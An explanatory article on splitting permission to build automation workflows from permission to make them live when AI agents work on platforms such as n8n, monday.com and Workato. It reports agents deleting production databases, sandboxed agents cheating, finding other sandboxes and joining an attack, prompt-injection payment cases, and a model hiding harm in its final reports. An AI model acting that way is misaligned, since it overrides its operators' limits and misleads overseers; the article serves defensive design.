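# Separating permission to create from permission to activate when AI agents build automations

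## What creation and activation mean on an automation platform

An automation platform, such as n8n, monday.com or Workato, is software for building workflows that run automatically. A workflow is a stored series of steps that act on other systems, such as copying an order into an accounting program, sending an email or paying an invoice. Each workflow has a trigger, the event or schedule that starts it, such as a new form submission or nine o'clock every Monday. AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out actions through tools, can now build workflows from a written request and, on many platforms, switch them on.

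An organisation can let one party build a workflow and another switch it on. Creation permission covers making and editing workflows that are not yet running, and activation permission covers setting them running. An agent with only creation permission can still do almost all the work of automating a process, but the result goes live only if a person approves it or it passes a check that the agent does not control.

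### Drafts, live versions and credentials

n8n and monday.com both keep the version under construction apart from the version that runs. The version under construction is the draft, and its trigger does not start it. Activation makes one version live, so that its trigger does start it. Vendors also say publish, enable or deploy, and n8n itself replaced its "Activate" switch with a "Publish" button in version 2.0. According to n8n's *Save and publish workflows*, the platform saves each edit to the draft within about five seconds, while production, the live system that does the company's real work, keeps running the version that somebody last published. One workflow can therefore exist in two versions at once, with different contents.

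A workflow that pays customers through a payment company needs a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its holder act on a system. The platform stores the credential securely and uses it to connect the workflow to the outside service, as n8n's *Create and edit credentials* describes. Whoever builds the workflow picks the credential by name and doesn't need to see the secret. When an agent builds the workflow, n8n shows it only each credential's name, identifier and similar details. This protects the key from theft but doesn't limit what the workflow can do with it, so an agent can build a workflow that spends money using a payment key the agent has never seen.

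Agents commonly reach a platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs offer tools for AI models to call. n8n has a built-in MCP server through which clients such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT can find, create, edit and run workflows, within the permissions of the user who connected them. n8n's *MCP server tools reference* lists `publish_workflow` as well as the tools for building, so an agent with broad enough permissions can turn a written request into a live workflow without anyone opening the editor.

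### A refund workflow in five acts

In a hypothetical example, a retailer receives refund requests through a form, and its agent builds a workflow that reads each request, pays it if the amount is under 200 euros, and passes the rest to an employee. The payment step uses a stored credential for the retailer's account with a payment company.

Creating the refund workflow adds a record to the platform's database. On monday.com, the tool described in the developer page *Create Workflow (Platform MCP)* makes an empty workflow and returns one identifier for the workflow, which stays the same each time someone publishes it, and another for the editable draft. The agent adds steps to the draft with another tool. The workflow doesn't run or send any refunds until someone publishes it.

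Editing changes the draft. If the refund workflow is already live and the agent raises the limit in the draft to 500 euros, customers notice no difference, because the live version still has the limit of 200. n8n works this way today, but before version 2.0, as n8n acknowledges, saving an active workflow made the changes live immediately. On a platform that works in the old way, permission to edit a live workflow includes permission to activate the changes. n8n still republishes a workflow without a further click when someone changes only its settings.

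n8n gives agents two tools for test runs, and both can have real effects. With `test_workflow`, the platform substitutes simulated data for the trigger, for every step that uses a credential and for every web request, so the payment step moves no money. Other steps run for real, including any that execute a command on the server or write a file. With `execute_workflow` in manual mode, the platform runs the current draft itself. The agent can supply form data for a made-up request for 150 euros, and the payment company will pay out that amount unless someone has first replaced the payment step's output with fixed data. n8n's *Types of executions* distinguishes manual from production runs by what starts them. A manual run happens only when someone asks for it, while a production run happens whenever the trigger condition occurs. A draft can therefore have real effects, but only once each time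 someone runs it. If a retailer withholds activation permission but lets the agent run drafts against the real payment account, the agent can still make real payments. Using a test account with the payment company, in which no real money moves, would prevent this.

On activation, n8n locks the workflow to one version, opens its production web addresses, starts its schedules and begins to respond to events from connected applications. From then on, each refund request under 200 euros leads to a payment, even when neither the agent nor an employee is present. If the workflow lacks a check for earlier refunds on the same order, the omission costs nothing while the workflow is still a draft. Once it is live, it pays the same customer as often as the customer asks, and a thousand such requests could cost the retailer nearly 200,000 euros, although no single payment exceeds the limit. The `publish_workflow`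 call, which activates the workflow, needs only the workflow's identifier. If the caller names no version, n8n publishes whatever the draft contains at that moment.

Deactivation stops the workflow from running in production. It does not recover money the retailer has already paid, and customers with valid claims must now wait for an employee to notice them. Many organisations could sensibly let an agent stop a workflow more freely than start one. That would be a mistake for a workflow that screens payments for fraud, because stopping it is more dangerous than starting it.

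### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it. A common example is the maker-checker rule in banking. One employee enters a payment, another checks and releases it, and the bank's system does not let the same person do both. If the first employee mistypes an account number or invents a supplier, the payment still does not go out until a colleague has checked it.

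*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this idea separation of privilege. It credits Roger Needham with the observation that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than a mechanism with one. Separate programs, organisations or individuals can be responsible for the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. The principle also applies to agents. An agent may misread the retailer's refund policy, which is an accident, or a customer may write text into a request that steers the agent, which is deception. Because programs can hold keys, the second key to an activation can belong to either an automatic check or a person.

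The next principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent can draft a refund workflow without the right to activate it, so under least privilege it should not have that right. The principle does not specify what must happen before someone else uses the right. The same paper's term for such a requirement is "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

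In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military with commercial security policy. Military policy concentrated on keeping secrets, they argued, whereas a business worries more about fraud and error in its records. One of the main commercial defences is to split an operation into parts and have a different person carry out each. Clark and Wilson extended this to the software itself: a person who may create or certify a procedure for changing business data should not also have the right to execute it on production data. With "agent" in place of "person", that is very nearly the rule that the retailer needs. The paper drew enough attention that specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October to respond to it, as recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. (NIST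 is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access authorisations that support the separation. The retailer would document that building the refund workflow and activating it are separate duties, then set up the agent's account so that it can build but not activate. Platforms vary in how far their roles and scopes allow this. NIST says the control lowers the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so two parties who cooperate can still defeat it. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an agent that cannot publish on the platform may still be able to activate its own workflow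 if it can read a server file containing an administrator's key.

AC-5 refers to individuals and roles, and software teams have long applied the same principle to developers. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, gives the example of contracted developers, whom an organisation can deny permission to promote their own code from development to production. An agent that builds workflows is in much the same position as the contractor. It should not decide when a draft goes live just because it does useful work and knows the draft better than anyone.

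Users of automation platforms have asked for this separation for reasons unrelated to AI. On the ideas forum of HubSpot, a marketing and sales platform, a customer posted a request titled *Workflow draft permissions / workflow publish permissions*. The customer wrote that HubSpot had separate permissions for editing and publishing marketing emails, but that anyone who could edit workflows could change live ones. Administrators could either withhold edit rights and become a bottleneck, or grant them and wait for something to go wrong. Another user replied that a faulty workflow had emailed their company's entire global database, and that colleagues were now afraid to use workflows at all. The company had since introduced a manual review, but the user called it "not truly enforceable" without matching permissions.

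These are customers lobbying a vendor for a feature, so the thread doesn't show how often such accidents happen. But the remark about enforcement is useful because it shows that anyone with edit rights could ignore the company's review rule, by mistake or in a hurry. An instruction to an agent never to publish without approval has the same weakness as long as the agent's account can publish.

### Approving an activation and approving a command

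Some programs that run agents can already ask for a person's consent at a different point, pausing before a tool call so the user can allow or refuse that one call. MCP supports this with labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Pipekit, a vendor whose MCP server lets agents manage workflows, explains in its *Tool Inventory* that clients such as Claude Code can use these labels to show warnings or apply approval policies.

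This kind of approval covers a single command, and the person who gives it is usually the one who gave the agent its task. The agent may make dozens of mostly harmless calls to build the refund workflow, and the request to publish appears among them and looks much like the rest. The labels are not a reliable way to spot it. Pipekit lists `create_cron` among the tools that only create new resources, though its name suggests that it puts a workflow on a schedule. The listing is fair in that the call destroys nothing, but it leaves out that a schedule makes the workflow act repeatedly.

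A person who approves an activation decides on a stored version of the workflow, with all its steps in view, and the decision covers every run that follows. That person can decide after the agent's session has ended and need not have seen the conversation. The point between proposal and execution where a person decides is called the human checkpoint. An approval gate, a check outside the agent that allows or refuses each activation, can ensure that no workflow goes live without that decision.

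Neither kind of approval can replace the other. Once the refund workflow is live, the platform makes the payments without the agent, so a user who has asked to confirm every command will not be asked to confirm them. A gate on activation does not stop the agent from manually running a draft with the real payment credential, because that run does not activate the workflow. A user who reads a confirmation prompt before the command could stop that run.

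## What can happen when one agent holds both permissions

If the retailer's agent can both edit and publish the refund workflow, a fault in its work can cause real payments before anyone else has looked at it. The cause may be an honest mistake, a misread goal, instructions planted in the data the agent reads, or reckless pursuit of a task. Requiring a separate decision to activate the workflow works much better against some of these causes than against others.

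Public incidents give a rough idea of how common each is. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an AI agent chose the harmful action. The largest group, with 82 incidents, involved planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, but most of those were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common causes among the 72 were acting on the wrong target (23) and "unchecked authority" (21). Unchecked authority covers high-impact actions for which a human process would require a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. An agent publishing a payment workflow on its own authority would fit this category well.

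The team also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five models on them, with and without the hazard identified as the cause in the original report. The models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better, causing harm in 12% of its sessions on the 63 rebuilds it completed.

### Four routes to harm

Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He later wrote that he had removed the safety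 checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

The agent might make an honest mistake with units in the refund workflow. Suppose the payment company expects amounts in cents, and the agent converts euros to cents twice, in two separate steps. A request for 150 euros is below the 200-euro limit, so it goes through, and the customer receives 15,000 euros. If an employee had to approve the activation and looked at the amount entering the payment step in a simulated run, they would probably notice the error. A missing step, such as the check for earlier refunds, is harder to spot because every step on the screen is correct and the employee has to think of the one that isn't there. A separate activation decision also comes too late if the agent mistakes the real payment account for the test account during a manual run.

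An agent can also build exactly what it intended and still be wrong about what its user wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that treated questions or requests for explanation as permission to change code. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) traces such failures to instructions that don't specify which operation to perform, on which object, or how broadly. The result can look like success. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of the production credentials along with the rubbish.

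Suppose an employee of the retailer writes that small refunds "shouldn't have to wait for us any more". The agent might read this as an order to go live, when the employee wanted a draft to discuss. Withholding activation permission prevents the agent from acting on that misunderstanding. It helps less if the agent has misunderstood the refund policy and built a workflow that pays before customers have returned the goods. That workflow would probably pass its tests, because the agent would have written them from the same misunderstanding. To catch the error, the approver has to know the policy and compare the workflow with it, since the workflow would match the agent's own description.

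Planted instructions exploit what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to the refund example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify which program is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

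The retailer's customers write the refund requests and stand to gain money from them. While building the workflow, the agent might read old requests to learn their format, and one of them could contain text telling it to exempt a particular customer from the limit. An agent with both permissions could add the exemption and publish it in the same session. If activation were separate, the exemption would stay in the draft, where an approver could find it. But if one step of the live workflow uses a language model to read the requests, a customer can plant instructions in a new request a month after activation, and no approver will review that run.

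The risk of harm depends on the model. In the rebuilt incidents of this type, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 28%.

Reckless pursuit differs from a misread goal because the agent has met a boundary and looks for a way past it. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to isolate them. According to Wang and colleagues, some agents whose task was impossible looked for a way to cheat through an internal store of software packages, and discovered there that other sandboxes held agents too. One of them set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents came to use. Although no attacker was directing them, 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

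The retailer might tell its agent to clear a backlog of 400 refund requests by Friday, and the agent might find that it isn't allowed to publish the automation. It could then run the draft by hand, once for each request, and pay everybody without activating anything. It could also search the server for a credential that allows publishing. Requiring a separate decision to activate blocks only the normal route, so its value against this kind of agent depends on what other routes are open.

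Wang and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions and approved only those the task had asked for. None of the five models caused harm in these sessions. Real approvers get tired and can be misled, so this result is closer to the best case than to what we should expect in practice. One of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, also finished its task less often with confirmation (7 of 27 sessions) than without any defence (94 of 234). Approving one activation should interrupt the agent far less than approving each action, but it also gives a person fewer chances to catch a problem.

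### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025 AWS had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises both sides, the sources said Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". They also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

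Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the event. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting. Amazon later added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

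The two sides disagree more about the cause than about the events. Amazon's rebuttal did not address whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, and the newspaper's own sources described a problem with permissions. If what each account says is accurate, the outage required both an overly broad role and a bad choice by the agent. Outside evidence doesn't establish how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the deletion and failed. They attributed this to the lack of detail in public reports, which give the harmful command but little of the session that led to it.

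The Decoder thought Amazon's claim of user error was hard to reconcile with its introducing peer review only after the event. That seems a little harsh, since peer review is also a sensible response to user error. But after diagnosing a misconfigured role, Amazon both fixed the role and required a second person to review access to production. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access to production.

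Kiro was changing cloud infrastructure in this case, not activating a workflow, but agents on automation platforms inherit their operators' rights in the same way. If the retailer's administrator connects the agent to n8n for convenience, the agent receives the administrator's right to publish, even if nobody decided that it should have that right.

The March 2026 outages on Amazon's shopping website were separate from the December event at AWS. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents in a single week. Internal documents seen by the Financial Times and CNBC listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and announced "controlled friction" for the most critical deployments. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice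 that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The peer review rule therefore relates to the December event and is not an admission about March. The wiki incident is still a useful warning, because a person stood between the AI's suggestion and the live system and acted on the bad advice.

### The PocketOS deletion

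PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system PocketOS used to test changes. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

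To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that the token could also delete production data. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the database and the backups stored in the same volume.

Rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived that Saturday to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane's post ends before the data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive had both confirmed that Railway recovered it within half an hour of the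 two making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

The customer and the provider described the token differently. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but this one had access to the whole account, and the page for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". In both accounts, the owner did not know what the token could do. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface that the agent called deleted immediately. Railway has since extended this protection to deletions made by programs.

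When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which is the "confession" in the headline. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Wang and colleagues disregard such accounts on principle. They found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The incident does show that written rules against destructive commands did not prevent one.

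An approval gate on workflow activations would not have applied to the volume deletion at PocketOS, because deleting a volume does not activate a workflow. But the incident supports NIST's warning that violations can span several systems, because an agent's permissions include those of every credential it can find. Separating permission to create from permission to activate therefore includes keeping such credentials out of the agent's reach.

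### Whether this is only ordinary access control

Amazon's remark that any developer tool could have caused the Cost Explorer interruption reflects a wider objection, that such failures are not unique to AI agents. Companies had trouble with broad roles, forgotten tokens and missing approvals long before they had AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that the confused deputy problem is also "not specific" to them. By Abdelwahab's account, Railway carried out the agent's request just as it would have carried out one from a deployment script.

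Experimental evidence also supports the objection. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2%. This suggests that an organisation that wants fewer accidents should fix the environment before looking for a better model. However, the experiment compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show how a person would have behaved in the same environment.

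The objection is mostly right about the remedy. Separation of duties and least privilege are the correct tools, and nobody needs to invent new ones for agents. But the objection becomes misleading when an organisation concludes that permissions that have worked for its staff will also work for an agent acting in their name.

Employees often hold wider permissions than they use. An engineer who can delete a production environment will usually leave it alone, because the engineer knows what runs there and would have to answer for the result. Organisations come to rely on this restraint without writing it down, and an agent that takes over the role gets the permissions without the restraint. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed the work. Their development environments also contained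 credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so no harm followed and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. This is a single anecdote, offered as an illustration, but no independent check would have stopped an agent if another task had led it to delete a table that mattered.

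AWS has since moved towards giving agents their own identities, and previewed a service that does this at its conference in December 2026. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions". That is a good rule, but AWS also describes the aim as giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for", and an agent working for an administrator could stay within that limit and still publish anything. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) makes the similar point that an agent running under a broad role can do whatever that role allows, even if the agent has its own identity.

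An agent's speed limits when a person can intervene. Nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so any human decision had to come before the request. Abdelwahab adds that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. The post offers no data for this, and Railway had an interest in saying it because its own interface had performed the deletion. Once a refund workflow is live, the platform pays refunds equally fast whether a person or an agent built it, but the agent can build it faster. An employee who needs two days to build the workflow has time to have doubts or mention it to a colleague, while an agent may finish in a morning.

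An agent that holds both permissions can repeat one mistake at scale. If it has misunderstood the refund policy, it can build the same misunderstanding into workflows for ten countries in one afternoon. Reported incidents are rising. Wang and colleagues count 13 without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But companies were also using agents much more, so these counts are weak evidence about the error rate per task. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, and the catalogue can't refute that. The argument for separating the permissions doesn't depend on agents making more mistakes, since banks apply the maker-checker rule even to competent employees.

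Agents differ most from ordinary software in their vulnerability to planted instructions. A conventional refund program treats a customer's message as data, so a polite request in the message won't make it raise the refund limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that a hostile request can reach it inside a document or an email. It is therefore riskier to give the same permission to an agent that reads customers' messages than to a script that only stores them.

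Kiro's own developers keep much of the speed by letting an agent investigate alarms in their production systems while an engineer decides how to respond. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written by a member of the team, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had written a diagnosis and a recommended action, which the engineer on call read before deciding what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information. The team is describing its own product, so we should expect some enthusiasm, but the retailer could do the same by letting its agent investigate and draft as fast as it can and leaving the decision to publish with an employee.

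## Dividing the permissions on the platform

For an employee to decide what goes live, the retailer has to remove the right to publish from its agent's account. An administrator first lists every tool and programming interface the agent can reach and marks those that can make something live. The administrator then moves the matching permissions from the agent's role to a different account. The list needs the most care, because a tool's name doesn't always show what the tool can start.

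### Listing what the agent can reach

The list for n8n is long because its MCP server has tools for workflows, credentials, data tables and conversational assistants that run on n8n, which n8n also calls agents. Some entries are easy to mark, such as `publish_workflow`, which makes a workflow live, and `publish_agent`, which does the same for an assistant. n8n tells clients to call `publish_agent` only after the user "explicitly requests or confirms publication". That is good advice, but an agent that has misread its user can break it while believing that it complies. It might think that the employee who wrote that small refunds "shouldn't have to wait for us any more" had requested publication.

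An agent can use `call_agent` to test an assistant. If the assistant pauses to ask for approval of a step, the calling agent sends back a value named `approved`. n8n instructs clients to leave that answer to a person, but the calling agent still sends it, so the administrator should mark `call_agent` as a tool that can approve steps.

Flowable, which sells software for running business processes, lets one tool both request and approve the publication of an application. According to Flowable's *Design MCP Server*, `publish_write` can publish an application, create a request to publish one, resolve such a request, and comment on it. Approving a request deploys the application automatically. Flowable applies the user's own permissions to every call, so an agent that should only file requests would need an account that can request but not approve. Listing each operation a tool offers is safer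 than listing only tool names, which would not show that `publish_write` can do both.

Some platforms save and activate an automation in one step. On Alteryx, an analytics platform, saving an edit to a workflow already on the company's server also publishes it unless the user unticks a box, according to Alteryx's *Publish a Workflow Version*, which describes the 2023.1 release. Pipekit's `create_cron` may also combine the two steps. On such a platform, removing a tool with "publish" in its name doesn't stop an agent from activating what it saves. The agent must either work on a separate copy that nothing triggers or have no permission to make the combined call.

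The list should also cover the platform's ordinary API and the steps that workflows can contain. n8n's *Authentication* describes a step that calls the n8n API from within a workflow, using a stored API key. If the agent can attach a key with permission to activate workflows, it can build a draft that activates other workflows when someone runs it.

Upgrades make the list out of date. n8n added `publish_workflow` to its MCP server in version 2.12.0, tools for managing assistants in 2.34.0, and tools for editing the assistants' instructions in 2.46.0. A list made on version 2.11 would have included no publishing tool. Administrators should therefore remake the list after each upgrade. Until they do, a role that grants only chosen permissions gives some protection, because a new tool that needs the right to publish will fail without it.

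### Roles and scopes on n8n

n8n divides permissions into scopes, which are named permissions that an administrator attaches to a role or a key. n8n's *Create custom project roles* lists separate scopes for creating workflows (`workflow:create`), editing them (`workflow:update`), running them (`workflow:execute`) and making them live (`workflow:publish`). A role applies within a project, which holds a group of workflows, credentials and members, and one user can have different roles in different projects.

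The documentation includes two example roles that come close to what the retailer needs. A "Workflow developer" can create, read, edit, run and delete workflows and can view but not change credentials. A "Workflow publisher" can read and publish workflows and view credentials, but cannot edit anything. The second role suits an approver well because an employee who holds only that role can't fix a mistake in the refund workflow and publish the fix unchecked. They have to send the draft back to whoever edits it.

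The developer role gives the refund agent too many permissions. It lacks `workflow:publish`, but it includes `workflow:execute`, which would let the agent pay refunds by running a workflow manually, and `workflow:delete`, which would let it delete a workflow that customers depend on. The retailer should copy the role and remove the permissions the agent doesn't need.

The agent also needs its own user account, because the carefully built role has no effect if the agent connects through an administrator's.

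n8n offers two ways to connect an MCP client, and they differ in how well an administrator can limit them. The recommended way uses OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application particular permissions without handing over a password. Each client then has only the permissions that the user granted when connecting it, such as reading workflows but not creating or running them. These permissions appear in a list of connected clients, where an administrator can inspect or revoke them. The other way uses what n8n labels an API key, a personal access token for the user's account. n8n generates it as soon as the user opens the relevant tab, with no step for choosing permissions, and a client that uses it doesn't appear in the list.

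OAuth is therefore the better choice for the agent, because it adds a second limit on top of the role's. Even with OAuth, all of a user's clients can see every workflow opened to MCP that the user can access, so two agents that should see different workflows need different accounts.

Custom project roles require n8n's Enterprise plan, both in its cloud and on a company's own servers. On other plans, administrators have the built-in project roles of Admin, Editor and Viewer, whose scopes they can't choose one by one. A smaller retailer still has an option. Since version 2.14.0, n8n has offered scopes on all plans for the keys to its ordinary programming interface, which are separate from the MCP token. The retailer could give the agent a key with `workflow:create`, `workflow:read` and `workflow:update`, leave out `workflow:activate`, and have it build through that interface. (The two sets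 of scopes use different words for the same right: "publish" in project roles and "activate" in API keys.)

This is weaker than a custom role because it restricts only one key, not the account behind it. If the agent also finds the owner's MCP token, withholding the scope from the key no longer protects anything. Before version 2.14.0, keys on plans below Enterprise had full access to the account, so an administrator should find and replace any created before that version. Editing a harmless live workflow through the interface is also a worthwhile check that changes stay in the draft.

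### How other platforms divide the work

monday.com separates creating, publishing and starting. The agent makes a draft with one tool, and a second tool, described in *Publish Workflow (Platform MCP)*, turns a named draft into the live version. An option on the second tool, `shouldActivate`, determines whether the workflow also starts running. With the value false, an employee could settle on a version on Friday evening and start it on Monday morning, when colleagues are there to watch the first refunds.

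The default is true, however, so a call that omits the option starts the workflow. More importantly, any agent that can call the tool can set the option to true, regardless of its instructions, so the retailer has to withhold the whole tool. monday.com checks a workflow before publishing it and returns an error if a step is missing or misconfigured. This catches an empty field in the payment step, but presumably not the missing check for earlier refunds, because the workflow is technically complete without it. The tool also runs on a preview version of monday.com's interface, so its details may change.

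Workato calls its workflows "recipes" and moves them between environments, which are separate copies of the system for purposes such as development and production. According to Workato's *Project roles*, a Builder can create and edit recipes but can't deploy them to another environment. A Builder can also review a deployment but can't approve it. An Advanced builder can edit recipes and both review and approve deployments, so the retailer would undo the separation by giving an agent that role. A Project operator can start and stop recipes but can't edit them.

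The Builder role includes the privilege to test, start and stop recipes, so an agent can start its own recipe wherever it has the role. Withholding deployment protects customers only if the agent has no role in production that lets it start recipes and the development environment has no connection to the real payment account. A Builder can also publish workflow apps, small applications that employees use to fill in forms or approve requests. An administrator who read only the summary, which says that Builders can't deploy, could miss both privileges.

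The person submitting a deployment that needs approval chooses up to five reviewers, and Workato's *Review and approve deployments* states that one approval is enough. Naming five people makes a quick answer more likely but adds no further checks. The retailer might want a rule about who chooses the reviewers, since a submitter in a hurry will tend to choose the colleague who approves fastest.

Activepieces, another automation platform, has a built-in approval step for publishing. According to Activepieces' *Flow Approvals*, the step applies only to projects marked as sensitive, and administrators are exempt. An agent that works through an administrator's account can therefore publish without approval even in a sensitive project. The exemption is convenient for people in an emergency, but it is another reason to give the agent an ordinary account.

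Some platforms don't let administrators separate permission to build from permission to publish. A customer of IBM's Concert Workflows asked for this separation in May 2026, in a request titled *RBAC to restrict Workflow publish permission for concert workflow users* (2026). The customer wanted delivery teams to build workflows and an admin team to publish them, but wrote that every user could publish and that the role settings could not prevent it. When the customer removed a related permission from everyone, users could no longer run workflows or set up new interfaces for them, but they could still publish through an existing interface. IBM lists the request as under review. This is one customer's account, but it illustrates the danger of assuming that removing a related permission also prevents publishing. On a platform like this, the retailer would do better to let the agent build on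 a separate installation with no access to real money.

### Running an unpublished draft

An agent that can't publish may still be able to make real payments by running its draft. n8n doesn't state outright that these manual runs use real credentials, but its documentation leaves little doubt. n8n says manual runs "attempt to mimic production executions when possible" and suggests disabling individual steps to avoid contacting outside services while building. Its *Pin and mock data* page recommends pinning a step's output, which means replacing it with fixed data, partly to protect live systems from repeated test calls. Neither precaution would make sense if manual runs didn't contact those systems.

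Pinning helps a careful builder but doesn't restrict an agent. Anyone who can change the draft in the editor can remove the pinned data. n8n also can't pin a step that has several main outputs or whose output includes binary data, such as an image. A guide on n8n's forum, *How to Build a Dry-Run Mode in n8n*, proposes a field called `dryRun` that the workflow checks before every step that sends, updates or charges anything. The agent can change this field too. The retailer would also have to switch the field off to go live, so it would never have tested the setting under which the workflow pays customers.

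Other platforms handle test runs differently. MESA warns users that a manual run acts as if the workflow were on, and advises them to replace the customer's email address with their own. Sana Commerce's *Testing a Workflow* describes a test mode that reads real data from the web shop and checks the settings of steps that would change something, but doesn't execute those steps. The second design is much safer for agents, so it's worth asking a vendor which one its platform uses before choosing it.

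The retailer would do better to leave `workflow:execute` in the agent's role and let the agent run drafts in a project where the only payment credential belongs to a test account. Without that permission, the agent would have to hand over a draft it had never run, and faults such as the double conversion to cents would be harder to find.

When an agent creates a workflow with `create_workflow_from_code`, n8n automatically assigns available credentials to the steps that need them, except for general web requests, which someone must set up by hand. If the real payment key is available, the agent's draft may receive it even if the agent didn't choose it. A credential can be available because it belongs to the project, someone shared it with the agent's account, or an administrator made it global, meaning open to all users. The administrator can check by calling `list_credentials` through the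 agent's own connection and looking for the key.

Where real money moves, the agent should also not have the right to run live workflows or retry failed runs. With `execute_workflow` in production mode, an agent can start the published version of a workflow and supply the form data itself. An agent with `workflow:execute` on the live refund workflow could submit an invented request for 150 euros, and the approved workflow would pay it. Even n8n's protected instances, which block most other changes, allow this call. n8n's programming interface also has a scope for retrying failed runs, `execution:retry`. If a run failed after the payment but before the workflow recorded it, a retry might pay the customer twice.

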